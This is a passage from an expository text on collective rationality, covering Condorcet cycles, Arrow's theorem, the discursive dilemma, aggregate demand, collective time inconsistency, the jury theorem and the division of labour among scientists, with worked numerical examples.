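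Buchanan and Gordon Tullock repeated the point in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. The members of a group choose separately, and a rule combines their choices into a result. They saw no reason to expect the results to be orderly, and doubted that order would be desirable.

### A council that pays for its own library

Suppose a three-member village council could turn its old schoolhouse into a library, a gym or a workshop. The table shows what each plan is worth to each member per year.

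| | Library | Gym | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| Ben | $100 | $300 | $200 |
| Cleo | $200 | $100 | $300 |

Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Ada and Cleo prefer the library to the gym, Ada and Ben prefer the gym to the workshop, and Ben and Cleo prefer the workshop to the library. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

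A clerk who controls the agenda can run a money pump on the council. The council has chosen the library, and the clerk charges each member $10 for every change of plan. Ben and Cleo vote to switch to the workshop. Ada and Ben then vote for the gym, and Ada and Cleo vote to go back to the library. Each motion passes two to one, and each member votes for two of the three. The council ends up with its original plan, and each member has paid $30.

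Looking ahead doesn't help them. Suppose the clerk uses the three offers that caught Mr. S., the professor who ranked three jobs in a circle:

1. The council can pay $10 a member to settle on the library for good.
2. If it refuses, it can settle on the gym for free.
3. If it refuses that too, it can choose between the workshop and the library for free.

The members can see that the workshop would win the last vote, so in the second vote they would really be choosing between the gym and the workshop, and the gym would win. In the first vote, Ada and Cleo therefore vote to pay, because they prefer the library for $10 to a free gym.

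Unlike Mr. S., a council can stop the money pump by adopting a rule that a defeated plan may not return. But the rule lets the clerk who orders the votes decide the outcome. When the majority's preferences form a cycle, and the council compares two plans and then compares the winner with the third, the third plan always wins. A clerk who likes the gym only has to keep it until the end.

Buchanan (2003), in *Public Choice*, recalls asking whether the cycle might be the best possible result. If the library won permanently, it would be worth $900 to Ada over three years but only $300 to Ben. If the majorities rotated and the building changed its use every year, each member would get $600. Buchanan wanted to protect minorities, since a stable majority can outvote the same people for ever.

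Denis replies that a group's ranking covers only today's options and doesn't stop it from choosing differently tomorrow. The council could also vote for a fourth plan, a rota. Going through the whole cycle in one afternoon, as the clerk arranged, doesn't help Ben.

Rotating majorities can also make everyone worse off, as in an example that Buchanan credits to Tullock. Farmers vote on repairs to their local roads and share the cost. Suppose there are five farmers, and a repair costs $100 but is worth only $70 to the farmer who lives on that road. Each year, three farmers can vote to repair their own roads. Everyone pays $60 in tax, so the three gain $10 each and the other two lose $60 each. If the majority changes at random from year to year, each farmer gets his road repaired three years in five, so he receives an average of $42 a year in benefits and pays $60 a year in tax.

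Buchanan calls results like this inefficient and unjust. He can do so without assuming that the village has a mind, because he looks at what happens to each farmer. This is the best reply to his own objection, since anyone can judge a rule by its results in the same way. One can also ask whether the results are consistent. Denis points out that Kenneth Arrow, the American economist Buchanan was criticising, meant only this consistency by "collective rationality".

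Buchanan's remedy came from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who proposed in 1896 that parliaments should require near-unanimity, such as five-sixths of the votes. Under this rule the farmers would not pay $100 for a $70 repair unless somebody compensated the losers. But one stubborn farmer could also block a repair that benefited everyone, in the hope of getting a bigger share. Buchanan and Tullock therefore wanted broad agreement only on the basic rules, which could then let majorities decide ordinary matters.

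### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way of turning people's rankings into a ranking for the group. Arrow asked in 1951 whether any method could do better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he imposed five conditions:

- The method must work whatever consistent rankings the members have.
- It must always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
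- If every member prefers one option to another, the group must too.
- No member may be a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.
- How the group ranks two options must depend only on how members rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five if there are at least three options and at least two people.

Denis sets out a proof that uses the council's own preferences. Call a set of members decisive for the library over the gym if the council ranks the library higher whenever they all prefer it and everyone else prefers the gym. By the third condition, all the members together are decisive for any pair, so there must be a smallest set that is decisive for some pair.

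Suppose the smallest decisive set consists of Ada and Cleo, who are decisive for the library over the gym. Only Cleo prefers the workshop to the gym. If the group did too, she would be decisive alone, and the set of two would not be the smallest. So the group must rank the gym at least as high as the workshop. It ranks the library above the gym, so it must also rank the library above the workshop. But only Ada prefers the library to the workshop, so she is decisive alone. The smallest decisive set therefore has only one member. In a larger group, Cleo stands for the rest of the smallest set and Ben for everyone outside it.

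Her power then extends to other pairs. Suppose Ada prefers the library to the workshop and the workshop to the gym, while everyone else likes the workshop best. The group ranks the library above the workshop because Ada is decisive on that pair, and the workshop above the gym because everybody agrees. It must therefore rank the library above the gym, however the others rank those two. By the fifth condition, the group will side with Ada on this pair whatever anyone thinks of the workshop. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that she is a dictator.

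People who want a workable method have to give up one of the conditions. The British economist Duncan Black gave up the first. If the options are high, medium and low spending on schools, few people will like medium spending least. Without such voters there is no cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

Black knew that this stops working when options differ in more than one way. Suppose three people vote on how to divide $90. A split of 30, 30 and 30 loses to 45, 45 and 0, which loses to 0, 60 and 30. The third split loses to 15, 0 and 75, which loses to the equal split they began with.

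The voting method of Jean-Charles de Borda, another eighteenth-century Frenchman, breaks the fifth condition. With three options, each voter gives two points to his favourite and one to his second choice. If three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B beats A by seven points to six. If C drops out, A beats B by three votes to two, though no voter has changed how he ranks A against B.

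Arrow believed that his theorem applied to markets as well as to votes, since both combine many people's tastes. Buchanan disagreed, arguing that people in a market don't decide anything together. Denis sides with Arrow, because buyers and sellers do settle how a society uses its resources, whether or not they mean to. But Denis suggests a better reason why markets might escape the theorem. A vote shows only which option somebody prefers, while a bid in money also shows by how much. The bids for each of the council's three plans add up to $600, so the plans tie instead of forming a cycle. But adding up dollars favours people who have more of them. If Ada were richer and doubled all her bids, the library would win.

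### Three judges

A group can also contradict itself about facts. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), by the philosopher Philip Pettit, describes a court that must grant a retrial if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
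| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a court should grant a retrial if either of two grounds holds. Each judge applies this rule correctly to what he believes, yet most of the judges reject the first ground, most reject the second, and most want a retrial. The court will refuse the retrial if the judges vote on each ground, and grant it if they vote on the outcome. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who called this the doctrinal paradox, note that the choice between the two ways of voting usually makes no difference, but in such cases it decides who wins.

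Pettit and the philosopher Christian List call the general problem the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit proved a theorem much like Arrow's. Any method that accepts all consistent opinions, counts every member equally and treats every question alike will sometimes leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete opinions. Christian List (2012) says the dilemma generalises Condorcet's. One can see why by treating "the library is better than the gym" as a claim that council members accept or reject.

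List and Pettit use this result to argue that some groups are agents. A court has to respect its own precedents, and a company has to keep its contracts. If such a group let the majority answer each new question separately, its answers would soon conflict and nobody could rely on it. One solution is to vote on the grounds for a decision and accept whatever follows from them. The court above would then refuse a retrial that two of its three judges favour. List and Pettit think such a group deserves to count as an agent, because it has a procedure for keeping its views consistent and those views can differ from what most of its members think.

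*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes the inference from group procedures to group minds. It tests the argument on how people use precedent and finds no real gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, though people seem to expect less consistency from majority decisions than from individuals. It concludes that the dilemma is a problem for people who design institutions and doesn't show that group minds exist.

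Even if List and Pettit's argument is right, it covers only some institutions. A court can notice that two of its rulings conflict and change one. Nobody reconciles the conflicting beliefs in a market, where one trader sells shares because he expects oil prices to rise while another buys because she expects them to fall. Buchanan's objection is therefore much stronger against calling a market an agent than against calling a court an agent.

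### Two rational shoppers

Markets can still show the same gap between members and group. Ana loves coffee and Bob loves tea, and each has $24 a week to spend on drinks. Each buys plenty of their favourite and spends the rest on the other drink.

| | Ana buys | Bob buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea costs $1, coffee $2 | 2 teas, 11 coffees | 10 teas, 7 coffees | 12 teas, 18 coffees |
| Tea costs $2, coffee $1 | 7 teas, 10 coffees | 11 teas, 2 coffees | 18 teas, 12 coffees |

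Ana and Bob are each consistent. When coffee gets cheaper, Ana spends her savings on tea, and the drinks she then buys would have cost $27 at the old prices, which she couldn't afford. When tea gets cheaper, Bob does the same with coffee. Now suppose the last column records the purchases of one shopper with $48. When tea is cheap, she buys 12 teas and 18 coffees, although 18 teas and 12 coffees would have cost $6 less. When coffee is cheap, she buys 18 teas and 12 coffees, although 12 teas and 18 coffees would have cost $6 less. No consistent set of tastes explains both choices.

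In the 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that if there are at least as many consumers as goods, rational consumers can together produce almost any pattern of total demand. Almost the only restrictions are that people can't spend more than they have and that demand stays the same if all prices double, including the prices of what people sell. An economy of rational people might therefore have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, or prices that never settle down.

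This is the reverse of Gary Becker's finding that when households choose at random, their total purchases can respond sensibly to prices even though no single household does. It limits what one can infer from individual rationality, but it doesn't show that real markets behave oddly. The proofs use hypothetical consumers, with tastes and possessions chosen to produce the strange result, and real demand may be much more regular.

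A group of rational people can also fail to stick to its plans. Maria and Tom always take holidays together. Maria gives next year's pleasures 90% of the weight of this year's, and Tom gives them 50%. Each discounts every further year at their own constant rate, so either of them alone would stick to a plan. They can take a trip worth 10 to each now, or wait a year for one worth 13 to each, and they choose the option with the larger combined value after discounting.

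If the choice is between this year and next year, going now scores 20 and waiting scores 11.7 plus 6.5, or 18.2, so they go now. Now suppose the choice is between years five and six. Seen from today, going in year five scores 5.9 for Maria and 0.3 for Tom, or 6.2, and waiting until year six scores 6.9 for her and 0.2 for him, or 7.1, so they agree to wait. When year five comes, they face the first choice again, so they drop the plan and go at once.

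Neither Tom nor Maria has changed. Tom cares so little about anything five years off that the couple follows Maria's more patient plan. Once the trip is close, he cares a great deal about it. As a couple they behave like Nina, who could not stick to her plan for drinking milk.

Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that if people differ at all in patience, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes and has no dictator will be inconsistent over time. Voting on plans that extend over time also produces intransitive choices. In the laboratory, Jackson and Yariv (2011) asked people to choose on behalf of others. Three-quarters favoured the present as Maria and Tom do, and fewer than 2% chose consistently over time.

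*Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency, which means sticking to a plan, from time invariance, which means using the same standard at every date. For one person with a constant discount rate the two go together, but a group may have to choose between them. Maria and Tom can keep their plan if in year five they still weigh their interests as they did at the start. But Tom's pleasure would then count for about 5% as much as Maria's, and for less every year after that, so she would soon be making the decisions.

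### Juries that improve on their members, and juries that don't

Condorcet also gave the best-known reason to trust a majority. Suppose the members of a jury vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. In a jury of three, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The majority of a larger jury is even more likely to be right. If each member has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is less likely to be right than a single member, and adding members lowers its chance further.

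| Members | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

So the same voting rule makes a group much wiser or much more foolish than its members, depending on whether they tend to be right or wrong. On a question that fools most people, asking one person at random works better than holding a vote. Only 17% of students working alone solved the four-card puzzle about vowels and even numbers. If 11 such students voted, the majority would be right about once in 200 tries. Letting unsure members cast fewer votes, as in the committee experiments, doesn't reliably fix this.

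The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes how the favourable result can fail even for competent members if their votes are not independent, or nearly so. If 101 jurors all believe the same expert, who is right 60% of the time, the jury is also right 60% of the time. The theorem can also fail if members become less reliable as the group grows, and Buchanan and Tullock give a reason to expect that. A shopper who chooses badly bears the consequences, whereas a voter knows that her vote will hardly affect the decision, so she has little reason to think hard. If 11 careful jurors are each right 60% of the time and 101 careless ones are each right 51% of the time, the small jury is right 75% of the time and the large one only 58%.

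Christian List, in *Collective Wisdom*, connects Condorcet's theorem to the judges' problem. Suppose a court has 11 judges, each with a 60% chance of being right about each ground for a retrial. If neither ground is true, a court that votes on the grounds correctly refuses the retrial 57% of the time. A court that votes directly on the outcome refuses it only 17% of the time, because a judge who is wrong about either ground will usually vote for a retrial. If exactly one ground is true, however, voting on the outcome gives the right answer 97% of the time, compared with 81% for voting on the grounds. A society that most fears leaving an innocent person in prison therefore has a reason to let judges vote on the outcome, even though the court may then be unable to give consistent reasons.

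### Ambitious and stubborn scientists

A jury should do better if every member becomes more reasonable. Philosophers of science have argued that this needn't be true of research. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a community of scientists with impure motives may do better than one whose members care only about the truth.

Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and have two methods to choose from. There is a 60% chance that the first method can find it, a 30% chance that only the second can, and a 10% chance that neither can. Each chemist who uses a method that can work has a 50% chance of succeeding. If all ten use the first method, they find the structure about 60% of the time, but five of them would do almost as well. If five use each method instead, they find it about 87% of the time.

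Now suppose that the chemists only want to be famous, and that one successful chemist, chosen at random, gets all the credit. If all ten use the first method, each has a 6% chance of fame. One who moves to the second method has a 15% chance, so some will move. They stop when seven are using the first method and three the second. Without anybody planning it, they then have an 86% chance of finding the structure, which is very close to the best possible.

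The comparison is a little unfair to honest chemists, because those who care about finding the truth, and not about personally using the likeliest method, would also split five and five once they saw that an extra person is more useful on the second method. The desire for fame divides chemists badly when the second method is unlikely to be right. If it had only a 5% chance of being the right one, three of the ten chemists should still try it, but none who wanted credit would. The model also assumes that everybody knows the odds, and it leaves out other things people do for fame, such as hiding or inventing data.

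Kevin Zollman has made a similar argument for stubbornness. In his computer simulations, scientists choose between two treatments, use whichever they think is better, and share their results. When everybody sees every result, the community agrees sooner, but it more often agrees on the worse treatment. If the better treatment does badly by chance for a while, everyone may abandon it at once, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

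Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%. In a first trial of ten patients, the new one will cure fewer than half about 17% of the time. If every doctor then sensibly goes back to the old treatment, they abandon the better one. If one stubborn doctor ignores the result and gives the new treatment to 100 more patients, the chance that it cures fewer than half of them is about 2%.

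Zollman's real-world example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

But if the new treatment had cured only 40%, the same stubborn doctor would have gone on giving 100 people the worse treatment. Zollman found that strong initial opinions and poor communication each help alone but do harm together, because the community then takes too long to agree. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran his model in 2017 and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small trials and two treatments that are almost equally good. With larger trials, keeping scientists apart mostly just slowed them down.
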